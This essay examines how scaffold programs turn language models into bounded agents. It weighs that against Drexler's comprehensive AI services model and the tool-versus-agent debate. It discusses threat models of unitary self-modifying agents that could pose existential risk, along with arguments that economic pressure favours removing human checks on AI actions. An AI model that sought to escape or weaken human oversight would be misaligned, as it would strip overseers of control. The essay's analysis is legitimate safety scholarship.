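# Scaffolded language-model agents as evidence on how cheaply AI services become agents

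## How a language model is turned into an agent

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model writes, and feeds the results back to it until the task ends. Programmers call the program around the model a scaffold or a harness. The model is usually the same general-purpose model that answers questions in a chat window. Auto-GPT, an open-source experiment, drew wide attention to the technique in 2023, and companies have since sold coding agents that use it, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

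How easily a scaffold turns a model into an agent bears on an older argument. In 2019 the researcher Eric Drexler described "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), a future in which general intelligence comes from a growing range of task-bound systems. Readers often think he expected agents to remain resource-intensive and rare. Whether a short scaffold program counts against that expectation depends on the kind of agent and on which of its resource needs one counts.

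### A single call

A language model takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and returns a continuation. The software developer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that text goes in and comes out as tokens, integers that stand for words or fragments of words. Images are also converted to tokens. Providers charge by the token, and each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call. Many recent models generate reasoning before the answer, which makes the call longer and more expensive, but it is still one call.

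The model retains no information between calls. A chat product seems continuous only because the software around the model stores the conversation and resends all of it with each new message.

One call is therefore a service in Drexler's sense. A glossary entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, defines an AI service as a system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Suppose a programmer pastes in an error message and asks for the cause. The token limit caps the computation, and the model returns a paragraph and stops. The programmer still has to open the file, change it, run the test again and decide whether to ask a second question.

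### The agent loop

Much of the programmer's work there is copying the model's suggestions to the machine and the machine's responses back to the model. A scaffold automates this copying with tools. A tool is an ordinary function, such as one that runs a command. The prompt describes the tool and the format for requesting it. The model still produces only text, but when that text contains a request in the right format, the scaffold runs the function and adds the result to the text for the next call.

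Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and calls the model. The output contains either a tool request or a message to the user. After a tool request, the scaffold executes it, appends the request and its result to the prompt, and calls the model again. A message to the user ends the cycle and returns control to the person. With a cap on the number of passes, the whole thing looks like this:

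```
history = [instructions, goal]
for step in range(limit):
    output = call_model(history)
    history.append(output)
    action = extract_action(output)
    if action == "finish":
        break
    result = execute(action)
    history.append(result)
```

*Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, a tutorial by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, expands nearly the same sketch into a working program of about 60 lines. Its only tool is the command line. If a command runs too long, or the model's output breaks the required format, the program adds the error message to the history so that the model can correct the mistake in the next call. The same team's mini-SWE-agent, which the SWE-bench project uses to compare how well models repair real software, follows this design.

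For example, an online shop's code might have a bug that adds discounts to the price instead of subtracting them. If the goal is "fix the failing test", the run might go as follows.

| Pass | What the model writes | What the program returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests: `pytest` | 11 passed, 1 failed: `test_discount` in `cart.py` expected 90, got 110 |
| 2 | Read the file: `cat cart.py` | The file's text, including `return price + price * discount` |
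| 3 | Correct the sign: `sed -i 's/price + price/price - price/' cart.py` | No output, no error |
| 4 | Run the tests again: `pytest` | 12 passed |
| 5 | `finish`, with a note that the discount had the wrong sign | The loop stops and the user gets the note |

ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes much the same routine for a request to fix a bug in a login module. The agent reads several files and fixes a style error before the last test run.

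The name `cart.py` appears nowhere in the scaffold. The model got it from the result of the first pass and used it in its next output. This dependence of each action on the last result makes the system an agent rather than a longer chain of services. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves the word "workflow" for systems whose code fixes the path in advance, such as a program that writes an outline, checks it, and then writes the document. A workflow may call a model many times without being an agent.

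Real products sit at various points between the two. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding tools. One, Agentless, runs a ten-stage pipeline with no feedback between stages. Another, Aider, has the user pick the files, and its only automatic loop re-prompts the model when a test or style check fails. In nine of the 13, the model chooses the tools and directs the search throughout. Whether a system is a service or an agent thus depends partly on the scaffold, and a programmer can build either around the same model.

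### The ReAct pattern

The loop has a research ancestor in a method that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, named for its mixture of reasoning and acting. They start from a standard description of an agent. At step *t* the agent has a context

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

where each *o* is an observation from the environment and each *a* an action. A policy π(a_t | c_t) gives the probability of each possible next action in that context. In the pseudocode above, the history list plays the part of c_t and the model supplies π.

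ReAct then enlarges the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An element of L is called a "thought". A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the context and so affects what the model writes next. In the table above, "Read the file" is a thought and `cat cart.py` is an action.

For the main experiments, Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a large Google model, without changing it, and put one to six worked examples in the prompt. The model could take three actions to answer questions using Wikipedia: search for a page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one page, ReAct got 27.4% right, compared with 25.7% for actions without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without actions. On the fact-checking set Fever, ReAct scored highest with 60.9%, followed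 by actions alone with 58.9% and reasoning alone with 56.3%. These differences are small, and specialised systems trained on the two datasets scored far higher, with 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on Fever.

The method did much better in simulated environments. With one or two examples in the prompt, it beat systems trained on between a thousand and a hundred thousand task instances, by 34 percentage points in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and by 10 in WebShop, a mock online store. So as early as 2022, a prompt and a loop could outperform agents trained for the purpose on some tasks.

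It is less clear why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts and traced the success in tasks like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problem, not to mixing thoughts with actions. Even substituting a synonym in an example could disrupt the result. This is a serious objection to treating the ALFWorld score as a sign of general planning ability, but a weaker objection to using the loop in engineering. The prompt in Lieret and colleagues' tutorial has no solved example, only a sentence or two on how to request a command and how to stop. Rombaut found that a ReAct loop was the main control structure in seven of his 13 tools, although 11 of the 13 combined several patterns, such as retrying after a failed test.

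### What programmers add to the loop

The history list already serves as short-term memory, and it grows with every pass. When it nears the limit of the context window, the scaffold has to shorten it, a step programmers call compaction. Codex replaces the accumulated items with a smaller set that represents them. Long-term memory has to outlast the session, so it must be stored elsewhere. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, thinks the most promising way to provide it is an additional set of tools, which in effect let the model write notes to a store and request them later.

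A planning step puts a list of subtasks into the history, where later calls can read and revise it. In Codex, this step is another tool. Sub-agents are additional loops that the main loop starts, each with its own goal and a fresh context window. They can work in parallel, and they keep bulky material out of the main history because only their conclusions return to it. Anthropic's engineers, whom Willison quotes, built a research system this way in 2025. Its lead agent saves the plan to memory first because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens.

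Scaffolds include file editors because models make clerical mistakes. In a common design, the model gives the exact passage to replace and the new text, and the scaffold makes the substitution. Rombaut found versions of this design in five tools and reports that it is more reliable than editing by line number. The details of a tool can matter a good deal. Anthropic's programmers noticed that their model made mistakes with relative file paths after it had left the starting directory, so they changed the tool to require absolute paths, and the errors stopped.

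Agents use browser and screen control for tasks that can't easily be done from a command line. The scaffold gives the model the screen's contents or an image of it, then carries out the clicks and typing the model specifies. OpenAI's help page for its Atlas browser, which Willison reproduces, gives the example of planning meals and adding the groceries to a shopping cart. According to a tutorial published by O'Reilly, agents for coding, search, browsing, email and databases all have the same structure.

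### Bounded and unitary agents

The agents described so far are bounded, meaning that each has a set task, limited resources and an end point. Willison's working definition is that such an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and he adds that the goal implies a stopping condition. A unitary agent, by contrast, is a single general system that pursues open-ended goals over time and, in the form Drexler argued against, modifies itself. The LessWrong entry similarly contrasts services with "agentic AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which works at open-ended goals for an unbounded period.

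Deleting the step limit and the finish test yields a program that never stops, which is only part of what would make it a unitary agent. Nothing in the loop alters the model, however many times it is called. The history fills up, and the scaffold has to compress it. The goal still comes from whoever started the program. A unitary agent would also need durable memory, some way of arriving at new goals, and, for self-modification, a way to change its own model or code.

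There are cases in between. If a timer restarts an agent every hour, and the agent has a memory file and a standing instruction to keep a server running, it has an open-ended goal even though each run ends. It is hard to say exactly when adding such features makes the system unitary, and people who argue about agents often have different points in mind. In an October 2025 interview, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that agents would take about a decade to work, meaning something like an employee who learns on the job. Commenting on the interview, Willison agreed about that sort of agent but said that coding agents that run tools in a loop were "here already".

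### Three costs

Conversion cost is the labour and money needed to turn an existing model into a working agent by adding a scaffold. It can be very low. Willison says a simple loop takes a few dozen lines of code, and a programmer quoted in O'Reilly's tutorial allows 30 minutes for a first coding agent. But Willison also says a good loop takes a great deal more work, and *Build an autonomous agent using this simple recipe*, an undated piece from the education company DeepLearning.AI, warns that the bare recipe had produced hardly any commercially valuable systems. Conversion cost therefore depends on whether the agent is a demonstration or a product.

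Training cost is the cost of making the model itself, including any post-training (training after the model has learned to predict text) on multi-step tasks. The ReAct experiments show that this is separate from conversion cost. Yao and colleagues tested two smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, on HotpotQA. With prompting alone, ReAct was the worst of the four methods on these models. After they fine-tuned the models on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct became the best of the four, and the 8-billion-parameter model using it beat the 62-billion-parameter model with any of the prompting methods. The thought-and-action format was the same before and after, so the improvement came from the training rather than the wrapper.

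Running cost is what it takes to have the agent complete a task, including failed attempts and human checking. It follows in part from the shape of the loop, since each call sends the whole history again. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each pass adds *k*, then *n* calls send

np + kn(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. With 5,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 more per pass (figures chosen for illustration), ten calls send 95,000 tokens and a hundred calls send 5.45 million, about 57 times as many. Providers soften this by storing and reusing the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt. Bolin says that when this works, the cost of sampling the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation and no longer with its square. Even so, in the 2025 figures that Willison quotes from Anthropic, agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chats, and systems of several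 agents about 15 times as many.

Knowing one of these costs is not enough to determine the others. A developer who writes a loop in an afternoon pays nothing directly for training because a laboratory has already paid for it, perhaps a great deal and perhaps with agents in mind. The finished agent may still cost more to run and check than the work is worth. The low cost of a bounded agent also does not show what a unitary one would cost, because a unitary agent needs parts that the sixty-line program does not have.

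## What the comprehensive AI services model expected of agents

Drexler's case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) was mainly about unitary agents. It responded to the worry, described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in a 2014 book, that a single AI system might learn to improve itself, become far more capable than people and pursue its goals in the world. Drexler proposed that AI could reach the same level of ability without any such system.

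Drexler wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as a series of online documents, which he shared between December 2016 and November 2018. The finished version came out a month before OpenAI presented GPT-2, an early large language model. His examples are therefore mostly translation systems, self-driving cars and programs that learn games by reinforcement learning, in which a training algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

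### General ability without a general agent

Drexler starts from AI research. He argues that if progress in AI lets people automate any human task bit by bit, it will also let them automate AI research and development, because that work consists of human tasks. Each improvement will then speed up work on the next. In Drexler's model this feedback runs through a field of separate tools, whereas Bostrom's system gets it by changing itself. One service might search for better network designs while another works on chips and a third prepares benchmarks, and none of them has to modify itself or know how to do the others' work.

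In this model, general intelligence comes from services that develop new services. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new type of scan and nothing suitable exists. Development services could interpret the request, clarify it with the doctors, propose a design, train and test a system, and monitor it in use. The collection of services would then have a new ability. Drexler calls the collection comprehensive because it can extend itself to any task in this way. In section 13 he writes that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI.

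Drexler relies on a distinction between learning and competence. People learn by doing, so a worker's skills change on the job, but developers can train software, freeze it and release identical copies that act without learning. A language model in an agent loop is frozen in the same way.

The alternative is a unitary agent, which Drexler calls an "AGI agent". In section 12.6 he describes it as opaque and as containing the machinery for its own development. His four claims about it concern how hard it is to build, the incentive to build it, whether it or strong services arrive first, and the barrier that services remove.

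### The difficulty claim

Drexler holds that unitary agents are harder to build than equally capable services. He says this most bluntly in his overview, where he calls self-transforming agents "strictly more difficult to implement" than automated research. In section 12 he adds that services can be developed incrementally through ordinary engineering, whereas an AGI agent requires conceptual breakthroughs, both to make it work and to make it safe. He supports the need for breakthroughs mostly by appealing to what other researchers widely believed, so this part of his case depends on how reliable their opinion was.

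In Section 13, Drexler argues that a single general mind would still have to do everything a large collection of parts does, even though many people find the single mind simpler to imagine. He equates open-ended self-improvement with fully automated AI research, and general competence with a full range of services plus the means of coordinating them. Assigning all this work to one agent removes none of it. If a breakthrough made such an agent easy to build, developers of services could use the same breakthrough.

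In symbols that are not Drexler's own, let *c* be the cost of developing all the capabilities, *k* the cost of coordinating them as services, and *u* the cost of uniting them in one autonomous system that can modify itself. Then

cost of services = c + k

cost of a unitary agent = c + u

and the claim comes down to u > k. The capabilities drop out, however expensive they are. What remains is a judgement that integration, autonomy and self-modification cost more than coordination. Drexler supports it from software engineering, where developers have long managed complicated systems by dividing them into modules with defined functions. That is reasonable evidence about programs that people write by hand. It is weaker evidence about trained networks, whose parts nobody designs separately.

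These are all development costs. For a language-model agent, most of them would count as training cost, while joining the parts would count as conversion cost. The comparison doesn't include running cost.

Some critics at the time thought services would be the expensive option, since developing so many differentiated systems might cost a great deal. Drexler replies in section 15 that developers compose new systems from components rather than cutting up a universal system. A self-driving car with a voice interface, for example, combines vision, planning and speech recognition.

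### The incentive claim

Drexler writes in section 12 that the practical incentives for building AGI agents are "surprisingly weak". Customers want a car driven, a theorem proved or a patient cared for, and they care about the quality of the result and what it takes to get it. No single job needs every competence. A translation service, for instance, gains nothing from also being able to develop AI systems.

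Separate services let a buyer ask for competing proposals, have one system criticise another's plan, and test a component before reusing it elsewhere. A buyer can't inspect the components of a unitary agent in this way. Some writers had argued that highly capable agents with shared knowledge and objectives would behave almost as one, so using several unitary agents might not help much.

Drexler accepts that competition in markets and on battlefields can lead people to give AI systems tactical control despite the risks, because they need speed. He sees little pressure to hand over strategic decisions, which leave people more time to compare options suggested by an AI system and choose for themselves. The writer Gwern Branwen, however, had already argued that competition would favour agents over tools.

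The claim covers only practical value. Drexler writes in section 12.3 that scientific curiosity and long-standing ambition will encourage people to build open-ended, self-directed agents anyway. In section 14 he says it is possible, or even likely, that people will build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. This example fits poorly with the rest of his case, because such a system has obvious practical appeal to its owner, and a set of services that wait for instructions may not appeal as much.

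### The order and barrier claims

Drexler expects strong AI services to come before strong unitary agents. The main statement of this claim is in section 29, which begins on page 135, and the reasoning is in section 11. An AI system must be good at developing AI before it can become superhuman by improving itself. Developers with such a system can use it for ordinary research right away, before anyone packages it as an autonomous agent. The order matters to Drexler because people could then use superintelligent services for advice and security by the time such an agent appeared.

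He writes that services "will (or readily could)" precede the agents. "Readily could" is weaker than a forecast, because it would remain true even if a laboratory had the option of building services first but built the agent first. He is also comparing services and agents at a superintelligent level. Applying the comparison to present systems requires the further assumption, which is plausible, that the same order holds at lower levels of ability.

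Drexler argues in section 12.10 that services that can implement any kind of AI system can implement an AGI agent, so they lower the barriers to making one. Popular summaries tend to omit this claim. He adds that, since so many people want AGI, someone will probably build it unless others actively prevent it. In section 14.4 he warns that such agents could pose catastrophic or even existential risks. In the abstract he connects the claim about barriers to the one about incentives, writing that self-modifying agents "lose their instrumental value even as their implementation becomes more accessible".

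Drexler therefore expected improvements in AI services to make unitary agents cheaper to build. How many people would then build them depends on whether curiosity, ambition and greed motivate people despite the weak practical case. He thought at least someone would build one.

### Bounded agents among the services

Drexler expected many bounded agents. His abstract describes agents as a class of products that provide services. He lists developing "stable, task-oriented AI agents" among the things a mature collection of services would do. He writes in the overview that people will want AI systems that plan and act in the world, and in section 13.5 he calls even general agent services "surely useful". In this vocabulary, a coding agent that repairs a failing test and stops is a service, even though it chooses its own actions.

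He also gives a reason to expect such agents to be cheap. Section 16 is about large numbers of agents doing similar work, with self-driving cars as the main example. Tesla was then producing roughly 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. If *N* cars send their experience to one development centre, the centre gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time that one car would need. It can also spread the cost of training over all of them:

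training cost per agent = (total training cost) / N

If training cost 50 million dollars (an illustrative figure), each agent's share would be 50,000 dollars in a fleet of a thousand and 50 dollars in a fleet of a million. Some of the running cost per agent also falls. A single agent that needed human advice in every unfamiliar situation might be an intolerable burden, but a fleet needs advice on each situation only once. Drexler estimates that if developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, a particular agent in a fleet of *N* has at most a 1/*N* chance of encountering that error.

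The formula describes bounded agents that become cheaper as they become more common. It leaves out the electricity and computing each agent uses while working, and it holds only if the agents' tasks are similar enough for one agent's experience to help another.

In the comprehensive AI services model, only unitary agents stay costly and rare, and only until strong services exist. "Costly" here means costly compared with services of equal ability. A short program that turns a language model into a bounded agent is the kind of product Drexler expected, although he didn't foresee the method.

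### How others read the model

The best-known summary gives the stronger reading some support. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a LessWrong post that shares the report's title, Rohin Shah (2019) writes that CAIS suggests "we will not have AGI agents". Someone who read only that sentence would reasonably think that any working agent was evidence against Drexler's model.

The rest of the post is more careful. Shah writes that the services will have an AGI agent's capabilities before anyone can make such an agent, and he ends by describing what the world will look like by the time the agents arrive. In the comments, he explains that services can themselves be agents, as factory robots are, if "agent" means a system that takes actions in the real world. As he understands it, Drexler argues only against monolithic agents that can learn any task and that optimise for a single long-term goal. When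 a commenter asks whether Drexler meant that nobody would ever need to design a safe superintelligent agent, Shah doubts that Drexler would make a strong claim about it.

Shah agrees with Drexler that modular services will come first for any given task, but he expects integrated systems to gradually replace them as developers get more computing power, data and model capacity. He notes that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end (as a whole, from input to final output) had overtaken systems built from separate parts. In an email that Shah posted with permission, Drexler replied that people who think agents would by nature be more integrated or efficient are under an illusion of simplicity, because they have hidden the mechanism in a box. The history of vision and language systems seems to me stronger evidence than Drexler's reply, but it shows only that training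 tasks jointly can be worthwhile, and a jointly trained system can still be a service.

In the same comments Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk, challenged the difficulty claim by asking why someone couldn't connect a planning service to a service that carries out plans, and give the pair access to the internet. He thought Drexler's section 13 mostly shows that a unitary agent would be no simpler than services, and he saw no reason why joining the parts should add much complexity. If it doesn't, dangerous agents would arrive at almost the same time as strong services, leaving no time to prepare defences.

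Dai's proposal resembles a scaffolded language model. Shah answered that Drexler wouldn't call the combination an AGI agent, because nobody has trained the whole system towards one long-term goal, its aim depends on what the user asks of the planner, and a supervisor can read the plan before the system acts. This reply works for an agent assembled from a finished model and a loop, but less well once developers train the model on whole runs of the loop, as Yao and colleagues did on a small scale with PaLM. Even then the agent may be bounded, so such training alone doesn't make it unitary.

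Shah agreed that the point was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone. He offered some intuitions of his own for why unitary agents would come late. One was that existing techniques produced systems that optimise over a limited time. Another was that machine learning was good at learning tasks but bad at explicit reasoning, and he thought of CAIS as a world in which AI never reasons explicitly as well as people do. The intuition about reasoning is much less plausible now that many language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

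Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on the model separately, worried instead that Drexler had replaced the fuzzy idea of AGI with an equally fuzzy idea of a service, which makes sense for present systems but might not for much more powerful ones. Dai agreed and thought "service" was the vaguer term, since it covers everything from image classifiers to strategic planners, with no clear line between the later examples and AGI. Dai defined an AGI as roughly a system that chooses whatever best serves a fixed set of preferences. Ngo didn't want that in the definition, because he thought it was an open empirical question whether the first system able to do everything we expect of an AGI would behave that way.

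If, as Ngo worries, every successful system counts as a service after the fact, no agent could ever be evidence against Drexler's model. Drexler himself writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. A test of the model therefore has to classify systems by features that one can check, such as who sets the system's goal, whether it has to stop, and whether it can change its own model.

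### What Drexler has said since

Drexler reviewed the report section by section in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought his abstract model still fitted quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had pictured specialised systems for specialised services. Instead, one general technology could translate, summarise, hold a conversation and write code, and developers adapted it to particular jobs with prompts and further training. He took this as support for the services view, arguing that general ability makes it easier to fill a specialised role. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* describes the omission of such general models as the report's main failing.

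He made a partial concession on section 12. The world so far looked to him like one of AI services, but he took language models as a sign that developers could reach general agentic systems more directly than he had thought. He still believed that services had reduced the value of AGI agents and expected people to develop those agents anyway.

Drexler conceded more on section 13. He granted that language models, by showing how one system can have a broad range of abilities, significantly weaken the complexity argument, though not decisively. The symbols *u* and *k* help to explain why the effect might be significant but not decisive. A general model comes with many capabilities already integrated, so building a unitary agent takes less further integration, and *u* falls. But service developers can use the same model and save money too. A general model does not supply self-modification, so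 anyone who wants it still has to pay to develop it, whether they are building a unitary agent or services.

Drexler made two other comments in the review that nearly address scaffolds. He observed that language models show intelligence without having goals, but that with a suitable prompt they readily play the part of a system that pursues a goal, and so in effect become one. He found this far from reassuring. He also expected the services that deal directly with people to interpret their users' intentions and coordinate other models, until they did much the same work as a general agent with the right goals. The services' own goals would stay bounded and spread over many components. If he is right, a user who sees only the results won't be able to tell whether they came from such services or from a general agent.

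Drexler still thought that powerful unitary agents were riskier and harder to develop than equally capable arrangements of task-focused agents, and he knew of no persuasive argument that they were more valuable. He attributed the continued interest in them to inertia, bragging rights and the habit of picturing AI as a person. The evidence available in 2023 did not justify this much confidence about their value, because hardly anyone had yet tried to sell long-running agents and there was little evidence of demand either way.

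Drexler's later writing keeps the same emphasis. In June 2025 he published an essay in his online newsletter, *AI Prospects*, on how specialisation transforms AI. In the subtitle, he writes that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role", which allows for general models by treating generality as one more service. An automatically generated summary beneath *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his recent work, lists when people might still want agents among the questions he leaves underexplored. The summary is weak evidence, but the incentive claim most needs updating on that question.

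Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits Drexler with sensing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet truly powerful AI as a set of interacting services and not as an inscrutable independent agent. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells agents, and he evidently sees no conflict between that forecast and the working agents in his title. His praise applies to the claim that services would come first, not to any claim about how hard a unitary agent would be to build.

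### What would count against each claim

Bounded agents that are easy to build don't count against any of the four claims, however many there are. A unitary agent that is easy to build is harder to interpret. It would count against the difficulty claim if it appeared before strong services existed, but it would be expected under the barrier claim if it appeared afterwards and developers had used those services to build it. A fair test therefore compares the agent with equally capable services from the same time and measures how much the services contributed to building it.

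| Claim | What Drexler expected | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Unitary agents are harder to build than equally capable services | Developers build a unitary agent for no more than equally capable services cost, without strong services to help them |
| Incentive | There is little practical reason to build unitary agents | Customers regularly choose unitary agents for practical work, although services that include bounded agents are available for the same work |
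| Order | Strong services come first, or readily could | A highly capable unitary agent appears when nobody has, or could readily build, services of the same ability |
| Barrier | Strong services make unitary agents easier to build | Strong services are in wide use, and developers who use them find unitary agents as hard to build as before |

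## The view that tools readily become agents

Wei Dai's suggestion of joining a planning service to one that carries out plans had a precedent in a dispute about "tool AI". In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he did not recommend donating to the institute, which worked on giving a future AGI safe goals. He complained, among other things, that the institute assumed an AGI would act in the world. He thought it could simply give advice.

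His example was Google Maps, which compares possible routes, gives each a score and displays the best one. The driver can ignore it. Karnofsky describes a tool as a program that calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and then summarises the result for the user. An agent does the same calculation and then executes the action. In simplified code, the two differ in their last line:

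```
best = max(actions, key=lambda a: score(predict(a, data)))

report(best)      # tool
execute(best)     # agent
```

Karnofsky held that programmers could separate calculating from executing in nearly all existing software, and so could leave the execution out. Watson, the program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well list its leading answers with a score for each. He expected AGI to work this way by default and thought such a tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

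### One added line

A programmer can restore the last line that another left out. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, had made this point a year earlier in emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) later made public. Tallinn called an advice-giving AGI inherently unstable, because someone only has to connect a trivial "master" program that keeps asking it for the best next action and carries out the answer. When he asked whether such a main loop would be easy to add, Karnofsky replied "Probably though not definitely". Karnofsky was unsure how much the resulting system could accomplish, since a program that can only send data might achieve less than a well-funded person with a body.

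Tallinn's master program is essentially the agent loop, twelve years before Auto-GPT. Whether adding it is a small change depends on what `execute` has to do. For Google Maps, `execute` would have to drive a car, and a route planner can't help it see pedestrians or work the brakes. Karnofsky told Tallinn something similar, that hooking a car up to Maps was neither easy nor tempting. But if the recommended action is a shell command, executing it takes a line or two of code. Separability is therefore not enough to make conversion easy, because the tool's output also has to be something a machine can already run.

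Karnofsky's tool could do more than advise. To answer the objection that it would need to gather data, he allowed it a fixed set of safe actions, such as Google queries, and more freedom once people had seen that the process worked. A program that chooses each query based on the last result is already a bounded agent.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute disputes that software normally works by advising people. He points out that computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without asking anyone, because getting human advice usually takes too much effort or adds too little. He also thinks `report` may be hard to write. If a system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may have no way to check the prediction. A useful tool would then have to be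 able to explain itself, which an agent would not, so the agent might be easier to build.

In a 2016 account on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, Karnofsky writes that he had once thought the tool–agent distinction might explain why AI experts seemed unworried, but gave up this view as he got to know the field. Other researchers have since revived the proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" trained to be non-agentic, but acknowledges that even a question-answering system affects the world through the people who act on its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) puts any agency in scaffold code that people can audit, so that the model itself only predicts. This safety plan makes use of how easy it is to add a loop. The combined system may still be an agent, but people can read its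 goals in the code.

### The economic argument

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that tools will become agents because agents will serve their users better. A driver wants to reach the destination, and directions are only a substitute for that. An investor would rather have the profit than excellent advice about which share to buy. Branwen therefore expects people to prefer systems that deliver the result, unless those systems are considerably worse than the ones that advise.

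A person who approves every action also limits how fast the work can go. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the limit. If the person accounts for a share *h* of the time a job takes, and the rest becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s),

which can never exceed 1/h. Branwen's example is a high-frequency trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay. However good the algorithm becomes, the firm can at most double its speed.

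The same law explains why he expects the pressure to grow. Suppose, for illustration, that a job takes 50 minutes of machine time and 10 minutes of human checking.

| Machine speed | Machine time | Checking time | Total | Speed-up from removing the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 min | 10 min | 60 min | 1.2 times |
| 10 times faster | 5 min | 10 min | 15 min | 3 times |
| 100 times faster | 0.5 min | 10 min | 10.5 min | 21 times |

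The human checker works at the same pace throughout but causes a growing share of the delay. Branwen concludes that replacing the checker can be worthwhile even with an AI system that is worse in many other respects.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players use chess programs during the game, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and relied on the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, Branwen writes, players increasingly won because their opponents made a human error, sometimes as trivial as a misclick. He also cites YouTube, which moved from a system that predicted the next video a user would watch to one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead author of that work called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years.

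Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together may slow the change. Ordinary errors can also slow it. If one unchecked job in 20 contains a mistake that takes four hours to repair, and a checker would have caught it, skipping a 10-minute check adds an average of 12 minutes of repairs per job. At one job in 40, it adds only 6 minutes, and the check is no longer worth the time. So the argument applies to a task only once the agent is reliable enough at it.

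The argument is also stronger for bounded agents than for unitary ones. If a person spends two minutes describing a task and an agent then works on it for eight hours, a system that chose its own tasks would save only about 0.4% of the time. Amdahl's law therefore provides almost no reason to build such a system, and so does not refute Drexler's claim about incentives. This could change if agents could finish the same work in two minutes, because describing the task would then take half the total time.

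### The learning argument

Branwen puts more weight on his other argument, that systems able to choose actions also learn and infer better. If he is right, tools will be less intelligent than agents as well as less convenient.

A program that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1, and each example shows only whether one point lies above or below the threshold. If the examples arrive at random, the program needs on the order of 1/ε of them to find the threshold to within ε. If it chooses each point to halve the remaining interval, it needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an accuracy of one thousandth, that is about ten examples instead of on the order of a thousand. Branwen cites results of this form from active learning, in which a model requests the data it would learn most from.

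He finds similar gains at every level of a neural network's development and use. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to keep computing. A training procedure can select its examples, and a search program can select the network's design. At the outermost level, a system can act in an environment and learn from what happens. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict moves in recorded human games, which brought it to a professional level. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it reached positions that never occurred in the human games.

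Branwen adds a short proof that agents can't do worse than tools. An agent can always decide to do nothing except answer questions, so every policy open to a tool is open to an agent as well. If V(π) measures how well a policy π performs, then

max V(π) over agent policies ≥ max V(π) over tool policies.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible policies, whereas a developer can use only those they can find within a given budget. Branwen himself adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. He predicts that agents will win, but concedes that they are harder to implement and may need much more computation to train in exchange for better final performance, so they may well cost more to make.

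Many of his examples also involve no agent in the sense that matters here. A network that concentrates on part of its input does so within a single call, and a search over network designs ends before the product is released. A translation service can benefit from both and still be a service. Even AlphaGo stops when its game ends. Drexler could accept nearly all of this evidence, since he expected this kind of automated research to produce services.

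According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AI may not strictly need to be agentic to reach superhuman performance, but economic pressure to reduce human oversight will still push developers towards autonomous systems.

### Whether language models confirmed it

After Auto-GPT appeared, Branwen claimed in an online discussion that language models had proved him right. He was replying to a commenter who had followed the debate since Karnofsky first raised it and had almost accepted the case for agents, but was put off by a "very surprising lack of agency" in language models. The models seemed intelligent without seeming to want anything, and the commenter knew of no alignment theorist who had predicted this.

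Branwen answered that the models show an enormous amount of agency. He said they write plans that nobody asked for because they have learned from text written by agents and so imitate agents. He recalled that it took only a few weeks for someone, in June 2020, to connect OpenAI's API to a command line and try to make the model autonomous. Developers soon gave other models access to the live internet, start-ups formed to build agents, and OpenAI added plugins and a system in which its models could run code.

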